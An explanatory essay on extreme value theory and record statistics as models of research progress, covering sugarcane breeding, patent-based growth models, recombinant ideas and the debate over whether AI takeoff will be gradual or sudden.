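# Extreme Value and Record Statistics of Research: How the Best of Many Attempts Grows, and What It Implies for AI Improvements

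## What does it mean to treat research as a series of random draws?

Extreme value theory is the branch of probability concerned with the largest or smallest of many random quantities, such as the highest flood in a century or the weakest link in a chain. Record statistics deals with the values in a sequence that exceed all earlier ones. Economists have applied this mathematics to research since the 1970s. If nobody knows beforehand how good an idea will be, trying it is like drawing a number from a hat, and the field uses the best idea found so far, which corresponds to the largest number drawn. Researchers can then give definite answers to questions that usually stay vague, such as how much better the best idea becomes when ten times as many people look for one.

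The subject matters for artificial intelligence because so many people are now searching for better ways to build it. Whether all this searching leaves large improvements undiscovered depends on certain conditions, and people who argue about the future of AI seldom say which ones they are assuming.

### The best of a hundred attempts

Suppose a hundred teams each try one change to a company's method for training AI models. Each team measures how much faster the changed method reaches the same performance. The company adopts only the best change.

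Each attempt is a *draw*, a single random value, here a speed-up in percent. Most draws are near zero, and a few reach several percent. The *distribution* describes how likely each value is, and is usually written as a function F(x), the probability that one draw is at most x. The *tail* is the far end of the distribution, where the very good results lie; a draw lands beyond x with probability 1 − F(x). The company uses only the largest of the N draws, their *maximum*, so the average team's result hardly matters.

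The basic formula takes one step. The best of a hundred results is at most 5 percent only if every one of the hundred is at most 5 percent. If the draws are independent, so that one team's result carries no information about another's, the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{best of } N \le x) = F(x) \times F(x) \times \dots \times F(x) = F(x)^N$$

If one change in a hundred gives a speed-up above 5 percent, then F(5) = 0.99. The chance that none of the 100 teams finds a speed-up above 5 percent is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 0.37. The company therefore has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, although each team has only a 1 percent chance.

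The chance of a speed-up above 5 percent does not determine the chance of one above 20 percent, which also depends on the distribution's tail. An *exponential tail* falls by the same factor for each added unit of quality. A *heavy tail*, here meaning a power law or Pareto tail, falls as x to the power minus alpha, so doubling x always divides the chance by the same number. The table gives an example of each, with 1 − F(x) equal to 100 to the power −x/5 for the exponential and to (0.5/x)² for the power law, which has alpha = 2.

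| Speed-up above | One draw, exponential tail | Best of 100, exponential tail | One draw, power law | Best of 100, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 100 | 63% | 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 400 | 22% |
| 20% | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% | 1 in 1,600 | 6% |

The median draw is almost the same in both cases, 0.75 percent against 0.71, so someone who looked only at ordinary results would have trouble telling the two apart. But the chance that a hundred teams find a 20 percent speed-up differs by a factor of about 60,000. There are also *thin tails*, like that of the normal distribution, which fall faster than the exponential, and *bounded distributions*, which have a best possible value.

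### From sugarcane to patents

The idea of research as sampling came from plant breeding. Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, started from the history of sugarcane breeding, in which a breeder grows thousands of seedlings from random crossings, then keeps and propagates the best one. They were also inspired by George Stigler's 1961 work on the economics of information. Their first equation is the formula above.

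Their data come from a breeding station in Barbados. Its older programme, which used random crossings, released ten important commercial varieties between 1902 and 1912 but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 the station began to cross plants deliberately for desired traits, and within ten years this new programme had produced fourteen important varieties. The first five took about 1,800 seedlings each and the next nine about 2,700 each, while the old programme took about 13,000 per success over the same decade. So returns fell while the breeders kept sampling the same population, and recovered when they moved to a better one.

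The model turns this into a rule. In each period researchers run n trials, and if the best of them beats the yield now in use, y, farmers switch to it. The expected gain is

$$\int_y^\infty \left[1 - F(z)^n\right] dz$$

which rises with n, though each further trial adds less than the one before. It falls as y rises. At some point even a single trial costs more than it can be expected to bring in, and research stops. Evenson and Kislev call such a technology exhausted, and they insist that exhaustion is an economic matter: good draws still exist, and cheaper trials would set the search going again.

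Basic research, in their sense, changes the distribution itself by raising its mean, widening its spread or opening a new one. The International Rice Research Institute widened the spread when it collected 15,000 rice varieties for breeders to draw on. If basic research raises the mean at a steady pace and applied effort stays constant, practice eventually improves at exactly the same pace. Hiring more applied researchers adds draws, which narrows the gap between what farmers use and what existing knowledge allows, but it does not make progress faster in the long run. Evenson and Kislev (2005) later applied the same model to the new crop varieties of the Green Revolution in developing countries.

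Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, the forerunner of a 1997 article, extended the idea from a single crop to a whole economy. American industry had employed a growing number of scientists and engineers over three decades, while the yearly number of domestic patent applications stayed roughly flat. In Kortum's model, an idea earns a patent if its quality exceeds that of every earlier patent on the same good. Each patent is therefore a record, and as the record rises, researchers must make more draws to beat it. With Pareto tails, the model also turns a growing research effort into steady percentage growth in productivity. Kortum assumed for simplicity that past discoveries never improve the distribution from which later researchers draw, though he did not dismiss such spillovers as unimportant.

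### What is left to find

Kortum's assumption defines the *fresh-draw model*, in which every attempt samples the same distribution, however much researchers have already found. If the hundred teams come back next year with a hundred new changes, their chance of a 20 percent speed-up is the same as it was the first time, although they now have a higher record to beat.

In the *finite-pool model*, there is a fixed set of discoveries, and each one leaves the set when somebody finds it. For example, a field can discover batch normalization, a technique that stabilizes the training of neural networks, only once, and a team that rediscovers it adds nothing.

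Which model fits better depends on the kind of result. Sugarcane breeding is close to fresh draws, because varieties compete for the same field, the farmer plants the best, and there are far too many possible crossings for breeders to try them all. AI training looks more like a pool, because improvements often work together, so developers keep the old trick and add the new one. Real research probably mixes the two.

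Three quantities are easy to confuse. If the best change found so far gives a 6 percent improvement, then 6 percent is the *best so far*, and more searching can only raise it or leave it where it is. If the next change to beat it gives 6.5 percent, the *record jump* is half a percentage point. More searching makes the next record rarer, but whether it makes the jump smaller depends on the tail of the distribution. In the finite-pool model, the *largest remaining improvement* is the biggest one nobody has found yet, perhaps a 12 percent speed-up. More searching can only lower it or leave it where it is. A claim that "the big wins are gone" could refer to the record jump or to the largest remaining improvement, and evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other.

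### The dispute over large insights in AI

People who worry about advanced AI have argued since 2008 over whether one project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest. They call the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI the "takeoff".

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues for a gradual AI takeoff. It reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will have built one that is nearly as good, and that earlier AI will already have changed the world. In a written debate about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Christiano linked gradual progress to the number of people looking for improvements. He said that a single project may leap forward when it adopts a trick it had lacked, but that the best projects in the world rarely do, because they "have picked the low hanging fruit".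 He argued that sharp jumps happen where few people have looked, as in computer Go when a large laboratory took up a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He expected investment in AI to become so large that no such neglected area would matter.

The low-hanging fruit argument assumes a finite pool in which the large items are also the easy ones to reach. Without that assumption, the argument holds only if the tail is not heavy. The two tails in the table show why. If search has reached 20 percent, one in four of the draws that beat 20 percent also beats 40 percent under the power law, compared with one in 100 million under the exponential. A crowded field waits a long time for its next record in both cases, but it can count on that record being a small step only under the exponential.

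The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar view from the history of innovation. He argued on his blog that most of innovation's value lies in many small advances, and that one AI team would leap ahead of the rest only if AI progress were unusually "lumpy". He proposed testing this with citations, whose distribution among papers has nearly the same shape in most disciplines. If machine learning were lumpier than other fields, its citations should be distributed differently. He acknowledged that citations might follow an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, but thought this unlikely. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he again described innovation as many small advances, with a few bigger ones occasionally.

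The difficulty is in the phrase "once in a while." If we draw 10,000 improvements from the power law in the table, their average is 1 percent and the largest is typically about 60 percent. That is sixty times the average, but only 0.6 percent of the total. With the exponential tail, the largest would be about ten times the average. In both cases, small advances account for nearly all the value. So Hanson can be right that most of the value lies in small advances, and the field may still have a very large improvement ahead.

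Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated Hanson in 2008 and again in 2011, thinks a few large insights may remain. According to *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson's summary of the live 2011 debate, Yudkowsky argued from "chunky" insights into the architecture of minds and gave six reasons to think that very powerful ones are still undiscovered. Against Christiano, he added that technical advances very often come in "places where investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". The Wright brothers' spending was tiny next to all spending on travelling machines. In the formula, N would then count only the teams looking where the insight lies, so if there are five, N is five, however many thousands work elsewhere in the field. Christiano granted part of this. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total AI research spending jumped from 100 billion dollars to a trillion in one year.

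Yudkowsky also denied that small differences in design make small differences in effect. A nuclear pile whose neutrons multiply by 0.999 per generation dies down, while one at 1.001 runs away. Humans have most of the chimpanzee's brain design and incomparably more impact. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers optimise AI for exactly that, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Part of this quarrel concerns the scale on which to measure a draw. Let quality X have an exponential tail with rate λ, and let each added unit of quality multiply the effect on the world by a constant, so that the effect is e to the power X. Then

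$$P(e^X > y) = P(X > \ln y) = y^{-\lambda}$$

which is a power law with alpha = λ. The same discoveries have an exponential tail when one measures designs and a heavy tail when one measures consequences.

Yudkowsky's examples cannot show how heavy the tail is, because people remember the largest draws and forget the rest. He allowed that his picture of technology might reflect "a selective focus of history on the more interesting cases". Hanson had made a related point about AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that surpassed all earlier Go programs without learning from human games. He wrote that one great earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, though two large lumps in a row would be stronger evidence.

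Neither camp is uniform or certain. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Steven Byrnes leans further than most toward fast takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that some future approach to AI could go from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence with 0 to 30 person-years of research, though he acknowledges that language models developed in a wildly different way. In terms of draws, his guess requires that a very large item is still in the pool and that very few people are drawing near it.

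One way to test such beliefs is to look at data on past records. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) used 1,552 record improvements on machine-learning benchmarks to address the takeoff dispute. They judged that sudden large improvements are unlikely but can't be ruled out.

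## How fast does the best result improve as the number of attempts grows?

The formula F(x)^N gives the chance that the best of N draws stays at or below a level x. For the speed of improvement, one representative value for each N is enough. If one draw in a thousand exceeds some level, then a thousand draws will on average include one above it, and the best of the thousand will probably land nearby. The *typical maximum* a_N is the level that, on average, exactly one of N draws exceeds:

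$$N \times [1 - F(a_N)] = 1$$

For large N, the best draw has a 63 percent chance of exceeding a_N. The arithmetic is the same as for the hundred teams' 63 percent chance of a speed-up above 5 percent.

### Three tails, three speeds

For an exponential tail with 1 − F(x) = e^(−x), the equation becomes N e^(−a_N) = 1, so the typical maximum is ln N. For a Pareto tail with 1 − F(x) = x^(−alpha) for x ≥ 1, it becomes N a_N^(−alpha) = 1, so the typical maximum is N^(1/alpha).

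For a standard normal distribution, the probability of exceeding a large value x is close to e^(−x²/2) divided by 2.5x. The division matters little beside the exponential factor, and leaving it out gives roughly the square root of 2 ln N for the best of N attempts. Majumdar, Pal and Schehr (2020), in *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*, derive this result and a correction that lowers it somewhat.

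The next table gives the expected maximum, which is the average best result over many repeats of the whole search. The normal draws have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the exponential draws have mean 1, and the Pareto draws start at 1 with alpha = 2.

| Number of draws | Normal | Exponential | Pareto, alpha = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 1,770 |

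These averages are somewhat higher than the typical maxima. For the exponential, the exact average is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N, which is about ln N + 0.58. For the Pareto with alpha = 2, it is about 1.77 times the square root of N, because an occasional enormous draw pulls the average up.

Each tenfold increase in draws adds about 2.3 to the exponential maximum and multiplies the Pareto maximum by about 3.2. It adds less each time to the normal maximum, about one unit between 10 and 100 draws but only half a unit between 100,000 and a million. Doubling the typical maximum of 1,000 draws takes 4,000 draws in total under the Pareto tail, a million under the exponential, and about three billion under the normal.

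The claim that more researchers find better things is true under every tail in the table, but it is nearly useless as a forecast unless we specify the tail.

### The three limit laws

Two fields with the same tail and the same number of attempts will have different best results because of luck, which the typical maximum leaves out. The central theorem of extreme value theory describes how these results are distributed. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett published the three possible forms of the distribution in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko gave a general proof of the theorem in 1943.

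The best result keeps moving as N grows, so the theorem first shifts it by an amount a_N and divides it by a scale b_N. Suppose that some choice of these numbers, with b_N positive, makes the distribution of the rescaled maximum settle down:

$$F(a_N + b_N z)^N \to G(z)$$

If G is not concentrated on a single point, then apart from a further shift or stretch it must have one of three forms.

| Limit law | G(z) | Tail of a single draw |
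|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−z)), for every z | Exponential, normal, lognormal and many others |
| Fréchet | exp(−z^(−alpha)), for z above 0 | Power law with exponent alpha |
| Weibull | exp(−(−z)^nu), for z below 0 | Bounded; the chance of landing within h of the bound falls as h^nu |

The exponential case takes one line. Put x = ln N + z into the formula for the best of N draws, and e^(−x) becomes e^(−z)/N:

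$$\left(1 - \frac{e^{-z}}{N}\right)^N \to \exp(-e^{-z})$$

Here the shift is ln N and the scale is 1, so the best result rises while its scatter stays constant. For the Pareto tail, substituting x = N^(1/alpha) z in the same way gives the Fréchet law. Its scale is N^(1/alpha), so the scatter grows as fast as the maximum. The best of a million Pareto draws with alpha = 2 falls between about 660 and 3,080 in the middle 80 percent of outcomes. For the normal distribution, that range is only about 4.6 to 5.2, and it narrows further as N rises.

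The theorem assumes that the draws are independent and come from one fixed distribution. It also assumes that a limit exists, which is not true for every distribution. Which law applies depends on the tail. The Fréchet law applies exactly when, far out in the tail, multiplying the level by c divides the chance of exceeding it by about c^alpha. The Weibull law applies when the distribution has a finite upper bound and, close to it, dividing the distance from the bound by c divides the chance of a draw landing within that distance by about c^alpha. The Gumbel law requires the excess of a draw over a high threshold to be approximately exponential when measured in a suitable unit, which may change with the threshold.

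Some tails meet none of these conditions. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) discusses one that falls as a power of the logarithm of x. This tail is so heavy that the logarithm of the maximum grows as a power of N, and no shifting and rescaling makes the maximum's distribution converge to a nondegenerate limit.

The Gumbel family includes distributions whose tails behave very differently in practice. This is why the theorem's frequent comparison to the central limit theorem, by which averages of many draws tend to a normal distribution, can mislead. One member of the family is the lognormal distribution, whose logarithm is normal. Its typical maximum is 3.6 after 10 draws, 22 after 1,000 and 116 after a million, compared with 3.2, 32 and 1,000 for the Pareto with alpha = 2. For the first thousand attempts, the lognormal looks more like a power law than like the exponential, which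 is also in the Gumbel family.

Convergence to the limiting forms can also be slow. Majumdar and colleagues warn that these forms are very hard to see in simulations and experiments. The maximum of exact exponential or Pareto draws converges quickly, but the maximum of normal draws does not. Even at a million standard normal draws, the approximation √(2 ln N) gives 5.3, while the true expected maximum is 4.9. A research field with a few thousand serious attempts may be far from the limit, so the actual shape of its tail matters more than which limiting family it belongs to.

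### The same discoveries in three units

The family also depends on the unit of measurement. Designs with an exponential tail can have effects with a power-law tail. Similarly, Kortum pointed out in a footnote that the logarithm of a Pareto draw is an exponential draw.

A *compute-efficiency multiplier* is the factor by which a new method of training AI models cuts the computation needed to reach a given performance, so a method with a multiplier of 4 needs a quarter of the computation. Suppose, for illustration, that these multipliers have a Pareto tail with alpha = 2. A table can then describe the best method found after N attempts in three ways.

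| Number of draws | Typical best multiplier | The same in powers of ten | Share of computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 1.5 | 96.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 99.9% |

The same discoveries follow different extreme value laws depending on how they are measured. Multipliers follow the Fréchet law, and progress looks explosive. The multipliers' base-10 logarithms follow the Gumbel law, and each tenfold increase in attempts adds half a unit to the best result. Shares saved follow the Weibull law with nu = 2, and progress seems to be stopping just below 100 percent.

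The right unit depends on the question. For a developer combining several methods, logarithms are convenient because the methods' effects multiply if they don't interfere with each other, and so their logarithms add. Someone who wants to know how much more training a fixed budget will buy needs the multiplier. A company that only wants a smaller bill for one fixed job cares about the share saved. A claim that AI improvements are "heavy-tailed" therefore has no definite meaning without a unit, and two people who agree on the size of every discovery can still disagree about the tail because they are using different units.

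### The chance of beating the best

Changing the unit doesn't change the order of the draws, so the best multiplier is also the best in logarithms and in share saved, and the next attempt has the same chance of beating it in every unit. Jones builds a theorem on this chance and uses it to connect the number of draws, the tail of the distribution and the growth of the best result. He found related results in the statistical literature going back to 1959.

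Let Z_N be the best of N independent draws, and write T(x) = 1 − F(x) for the tail. The chance that one more draw beats the best is T(Z_N). It shrinks as N grows, so Jones multiplies it by N:

$$M_N = N \times T(Z_N)$$

He proves that M_N tends to a standard exponential random variable, which has mean 1 and exceeds any m with probability e^(−m). The tail only has to be continuous and strictly decreasing.

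The proof is short. M_N is at least m exactly when T(Z_N) is at least m/N. Because T decreases, this happens when Z_N lies at or below the level x_m at which T(x_m) = m/N. All N draws must then lie at or below x_m, and each does so with probability 1 − m/N. Therefore

$$P(M_N \ge m) = \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^N \to e^{-m}$$

The answer does not depend on the distribution F. After 1,000 attempts, the next one has on average about a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating the best, whether the tail is normal, exponential, Pareto or bounded. The chance in any one field varies widely, depending on how lucky its past attempts were. In one field out of ten, the current best is so good that the chance is below about 1 in 9,500, while in another one out of ten it is above 1 in 430.

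We can also measure luck in attempts. A field whose luck is at the tenth percentile needs about 22 times as many attempts as one at the ninetieth to reach the same best result, whatever the shape of the tail. A leading laboratory's advantage can therefore look like evidence of much greater effort or skill when a few lucky draws would explain it.

Inverting the theorem also recovers the limit laws. If E is the standard exponential variable, then Z_N is approximately the level at which the tail equals E/N. This level is ln N − ln E for the exponential tail and (N/E)^(1/alpha) for the Pareto. Luck, represented by E, therefore adds −ln E to the best result in the exponential case and multiplies it by E^(−1/alpha) in the Pareto case.

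### Steady growth from a power law

Economists want to know which tails can produce the steady percentage growth that rich economies have had for more than a century. Let the cumulative number of draws grow at a rate g per year. With a Pareto tail, the typical best result is

$$N^{1/\alpha} = N_0^{1/\alpha} \, e^{(g/\alpha)t}$$

so it grows at g/alpha per year. If cumulative research grows by 4 percent a year and alpha is 2, productivity grows by 2 percent. This is Kortum's result. A heavier tail, with a smaller alpha, gives faster growth from the same effort. If the number of researchers stops growing, cumulative draws continue to rise but by an ever smaller percentage, and growth fades away.

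Under his assumptions the Pareto tail is also the only one that works. In his model, exponentially growing research yields a constant flow of patents whatever the tail, because a patent is a record and record frequency depends only on the number of draws. Steady growth then requires each patent to bring the same percentage improvement on average, however advanced the technology already is. Kortum looks for a tail under which the whole distribution of percentage improvements stays the same at every level. The chance that a draw exceeds xy, given that it exceeds x, must then equal the chance that a draw exceeds y in the first place:

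$$\frac{1 - F(xy)}{1 - F(x)} = 1 - F(y)$$

Only a power of y satisfies this for all x and y. With an exponential tail, exponentially growing research raises productivity by a constant amount each year, so productivity's percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

In Kortum's model, 1/alpha is also the percentage rise in productivity that follows a 1 percent rise in cumulative research. Kortum reports that econometric estimates of this figure are generally below 0.1, which puts alpha above 10. Doubling the best result would then take more than a thousand times as many draws. When he fitted the model to estimates of this kind, industrial research accounted for only 10 to 20 percent of observed productivity growth.

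### Steady growth from combinations

Jones thought it odd to assume a Pareto tail, since economists elsewhere derive such tails from something else. His alternative keeps thin or exponential tails and changes the number of draws. He argues that ideas are recipes that combine ingredients. If a recipe can include or leave out each of n ingredients, there are 2^n possible recipes. Most of them, like chicken ice cream (an example Jones takes from the economist George Akerlof), are worthless.

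With N = 2^n draws from an exponential tail, the typical best result is

$$\ln(2^n) = n \ln 2 \approx 0.69\,n$$

Suppose every combination of ingredients is a recipe, and recipe quality follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Twenty ingredients then give about a million recipes, the best with a quality near 14. Forty ingredients give about a trillion recipes, the best with a quality near 28. The best quality, which determines productivity, is proportional to the number of ingredients, so if that number grows by 2 percent a year, productivity does too. If quality is normally distributed instead, the best quality grows with the square root of the number of ingredients, so productivity grows half as fast as the number of ingredients.

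Some members of the Gumbel family do not give this steady growth. With 2^n recipes, lognormal draws make growth accelerate without limit. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, has a tail so thin that the best result gains only a constant amount per year. Jones derives the exact condition for steady growth, which the exponential, the normal and several other standard distributions meet.

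The weak point is that someone has to evaluate all these recipes, and nobody can try a trillion combinations. Jones acknowledges this, but replies that people may discard bad combinations like chicken ice cream at a glance and spend time only on promising ones, as chess grandmasters do with lines of play. In the simplest version of his model, the number of new records per researcher is constant, so each researcher would need to examine only a constant number of serious ideas.

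That is a reasonable description of expertise, but it uses "draw" much more loosely than to mean an experiment. It also assumes that experts can recognise the best recipe without trying it, which is doubtful in a field where people often cannot explain why a method works. Jones also treats recipes as independent, although two recipes that share 39 of their 40 ingredients will usually be about equally good. He leaves correlated recipes to later work.

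### Patents, papers and drugs

If every patent is a record, Kortum's model predicts that the number of valuable ideas each year stays constant, while Jones's predicts that it grows exponentially. In Jones's model, thin tails make each new idea a smaller percentage improvement, so the economy needs more of them.

Kortum was right that patenting had been flat, with American inventors receiving about 40,000 patents in 1915, in 1950 and in 1985. But Jones shows that by 2019 they were receiving 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. He calculates that in Kortum's model a rise this large would have made economic growth about eight times faster, which did not happen. Kortum had left out foreign patents because they mostly result from research done elsewhere. Jones counts them because an economy benefits from ideas wherever they originate.

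Changes in patent law could explain part of the rise, so Jones looked at other measures:

- Patents that a text analysis had marked as breakthroughs, being unlike earlier patents and similar to later ones, grew by 3.9 percent a year between 1950 and 2002, or 2.0 percent without computers and electronics.
- Between 1950 and 1990, before most of the legal changes had their effect, patenting grew in 121 of 129 technology classes.
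- Academic publications have grown by 3.3 to 4.4 percent a year since 1970.

This favours Jones, though less firmly than the totals suggest. The breakthrough series collapsed in the Second World War, was roughly flat from 1950 to 1980, as Kortum's model predicts, and then rose about eightfold by 2002. Patents and papers are also poor proxies for records. A paper can be published without beating any earlier result. In Kortum's model, the flow of patents is g times the number of different goods, and he holds that number fixed. If an economy invents new kinds of product, it will grant more patents whatever the shape of the tail.

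Jones's own discussion also contains evidence against his model. Thin tails would make percentage differences in productivity between firms shrink towards zero, and he concedes that the model needs a separate explanation for the differences that exist.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the decline in patents per unit of research that Kortum set out to explain. The study linked patents to census records for all American firms with employees and found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. The decline appears only among publicly traded firms, which account for a falling share of patents. Kortum's model requires patents per unit of research to fall whenever research keeps growing exponentially. Jones's model allows them to rise or fall, so it can accommodate the finding more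 easily, but the finding is also a weaker test of it.

*Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) examines combinations directly, using 13,786 anti-allergic drugs that companies developed between 1990 and 2010. An algorithm split each molecule into functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how a drug behaves in the body. Only 13 percent of the drugs contained a group that no earlier drug in the data had used. Another 79 percent combined known groups in a way that was new to the company, or 65 percent counting only combinations new to the whole market. Over the two decades, the share of drugs with a new group fell from 20 to 8 percent.

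Jones's premise that inventions are mostly combinations therefore holds up well in this industry. In Teng's growth model, fitted to the same data, removing recombination cuts growth by 80 percent in the short run and eventually to zero. But the number of new drugs stayed near 650 a year throughout, which matches Kortum's prediction of a constant flow.

Drug combinations may not multiply as fast as Jones's model requires. The average drug in Teng's data contains about five functional groups, drawn from a stock of 1,044. The number of possible sets of five grows roughly as the fifth power of the stock, so doubling the stock multiplies the sets by 32, whereas doubling the ingredients in Jones's model squares the number of recipes. With an exponential tail, a fifth power is far too slow to sustain steady percentage growth. Jones's mechanism requires recipes that can keep getting longer, but a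 drug molecule can't keep growing, and the average in Teng's data rose only from 4.3 groups to 5.4. AI training methods may have more room to grow, since developers can combine dozens of changes in one system, although each serious test of a combination requires computation.

### Can any series be made to fit?

Nobody observes the number of draws in a whole economy, and this gives the sceptic an opening. Take any rising series of best results and any continuous tail without an upper bound. Set the number of draws at each date to

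$$N_t = \frac{1}{1 - F(Z_t)}$$

and the typical maximum follows the series exactly. A modeller who may choose the sampling rate freely can therefore explain steady growth, stagnation or an explosion with whatever tail he likes. Jones presents the generality of his theorem as an advantage, since it works for any continuous distribution and any path of draws. For someone trying to learn the tail from data it is a problem.

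Suppose the best result grows by 2 percent a year for a century, which multiplies it by about 7.4. If the century starts after the first 1,000 draws, the total number of draws needed by the end is different for each tail.

| Tail | Total draws needed after a century |
|---|---|
| Pareto, alpha = 2 | 55,000 |
| Lognormal | 5.6 million |
| Exponential | about 10^22 |
| Normal | about 10^115 |

Whether the exponential distribution is plausible depends on what the modeller counts as an attempt. It requires 10^22 attempts, so it is ruled out if each attempt is an experiment, because no civilisation could run that many. If each attempt is a recipe, however, 74 ingredients can be combined in enough ways. Even the normal distribution, which requires more attempts, needs only about 380 ingredients.

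Fort and colleagues make a similar complaint about another part of growth economics. Some models include a parameter for how quickly ideas become harder to find, and economists can always match the data by giving the parameter a new value for each industry and period.

The remedy is to determine the number of draws, N, from separate evidence. Where people have logged every attempt, as in programming contests or on AI benchmarks, N is known, so the growth of the best result provides evidence about the tail. Even without a log, the number of records helps, because under fresh draws it depends only on N, while the sizes of the records also depend on the tail. Jones's use of patents is a rough version of this test. A stricter version is possible when both attempts and records are known, and it casts doubt on the fresh-draw model itself. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang,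 2026) found that records in nine domains accumulate faster than they would under independent draws from any fixed distribution.

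## How often do new records appear when the number of researchers keeps growing?

Whether a draw is a record depends only on how it ranks among the draws so far. Suppose ten teams, one after another, each try one change to a training method. If the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, the best of the ten is equally likely to be any of them, so the tenth is a record with probability 1/10. The argument works for every N:

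$$P(\text{draw } N \text{ is a record}) = \frac{1}{N}$$

By convention the first draw counts as a record. Adding up the chances gives the expected number of records:

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N} \approx \ln N + 0.577$$

That makes an average of 2.9 records in ten draws, 7.5 in a thousand and 14.4 in a million, whether the tail is thin or heavy. This sum also equals the expected maximum of N exponential draws, because each new record then adds one unit to the maximum on average.

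Glick's 1978 paper *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* reported that even mathematicians guess far too many records for long sequences. Glick checked the formula against 65 years of Vancouver weather, counting record highs and lows for each calendar month, forwards and backwards in time. The formula gives 4.76 records per series, and the averages were 4.77 for rainfall and 4.67 for sunshine. In the 1950s, F. G. Foster and A. Stuart had pointed out that records were much more common in British athletics than in Oxford's rainfall. The chance of ten or more records in a hundred independent draws is below 5 percent, so a count that high suggests that the draws are improving, or that there were more of them than anyone logged.

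The 1/N law also assumes that results never tie, but real measurements do tie because people round them. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) reports that rounding hardly matters when the distribution has a heavy tail, but that when the distribution is bounded, rounding makes it very rare for a result to exceed the old record rather than tie it. If a benchmark score can't exceed 100 percent and developers report it to the nearest percentage point, many real improvements near the top will look like ties.

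### Why the waits get longer

Records in the fresh-draw model are independent events. For draws 5 and 20 both to be records, draw 5 must be the best of the first five (probability 1/5), draw 20 must be the best of draws 6 to 20 (1/15), and the best of all twenty must fall among the last fifteen (15/20). None of these events affects the others, so

$$\frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{15} \times \frac{15}{20} = \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{20}$$

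which is the product of the two separate chances. A run of recent records therefore doesn't make another more likely, and a long drought doesn't mean that one is due. The count varies a good deal by luck: for a thousand draws its standard deviation is 2.4, so five records and ten records are both unremarkable.

After n draws, the next record comes later than draw m only if the best of all m draws is among the first n, which has probability n/m. A field that has made 1,000 attempts therefore has a one in two chance of needing more than 1,000 further attempts to set its next record, a one in ten chance of needing more than 9,000, and a one in a hundred chance of needing more than 99,000. These chances fall so slowly that the expected wait, which is their sum over all m from n upward, is infinite. A new record is still certain to come eventually, but the average wait across many such fields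 does not converge as more fields are included, because a few extremely long waits dominate it.

The median wait for the next record is finite and grows by a factor of about e, or 2.7, with each record. Glick gives it as 4 draws after the second record, then 10, 26, 69, 183 and 490 after the next five, and 1,316 after the eighth. This is because, once several records have passed, the draw number of one record divided by that of the next is approximately uniform between 0 and 1. If U is that ratio, the next record comes at 1/U times the draw number of the last. The median of 1/U is 2 and its mean is infinite, but the mean of its natural logarithm is 1. The logarithms add up over many records, so record number r arrives at roughly draw e^r, though luck can change this by a large factor.

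A million draws produce about 14 records on average. The biologists Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin argued from average waiting times that the number of records grows as the base-2 logarithm of N, which would give about 20. Krug and Jain, in *Breaking records in the evolutionary race*, traced the error to the fact that the expected wait for the next record is infinite.

### More draws every year

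The number of years between records depends on how the number of attempts per year changes. If it stays constant, year t contains 1/t of all attempts so far, so it has a 1/t chance of producing a new best, regardless of the field's size. In its fiftieth year, a field with ten researchers has a 2 percent chance of beating its previous best, and so does a field with ten thousand.

In 1975 the statistician Mark Yang worked out what happens when the number of draws differs from one period to the next. The best draw to date is still equally likely to be any of them, so

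$$P(\text{this period holds a record}) = \frac{\text{draws in this period}}{\text{all draws to date}}$$

If the number of attempts per period grows by a factor of a each period, the latest period's share of all attempts so far settles at (a − 1)/a. With yearly doubling, for example, the latest year contains about half of all attempts ever made, so it has about a 50 percent chance of containing the best one. This chance stays constant because growth exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of beating the record. The expected wait for a new record is a/(a − 1) periods, or two years in this example, whereas without growth it is infinite.

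Yang asked whether population growth could explain why Olympic records fall so often. Krug recounts in *Records in a changing world* that Yang estimated the population grows by a factor of about 1.08 between one Olympics and the next. At that rate, the chance of a record in a given event is 0.08/1.08, or about 7 percent per games, which means one record every 54 years. Real records fell much more often, so Yang concluded that population growth was not the main cause. The number of competitors would have to double every four years for records to fall at half of all games.

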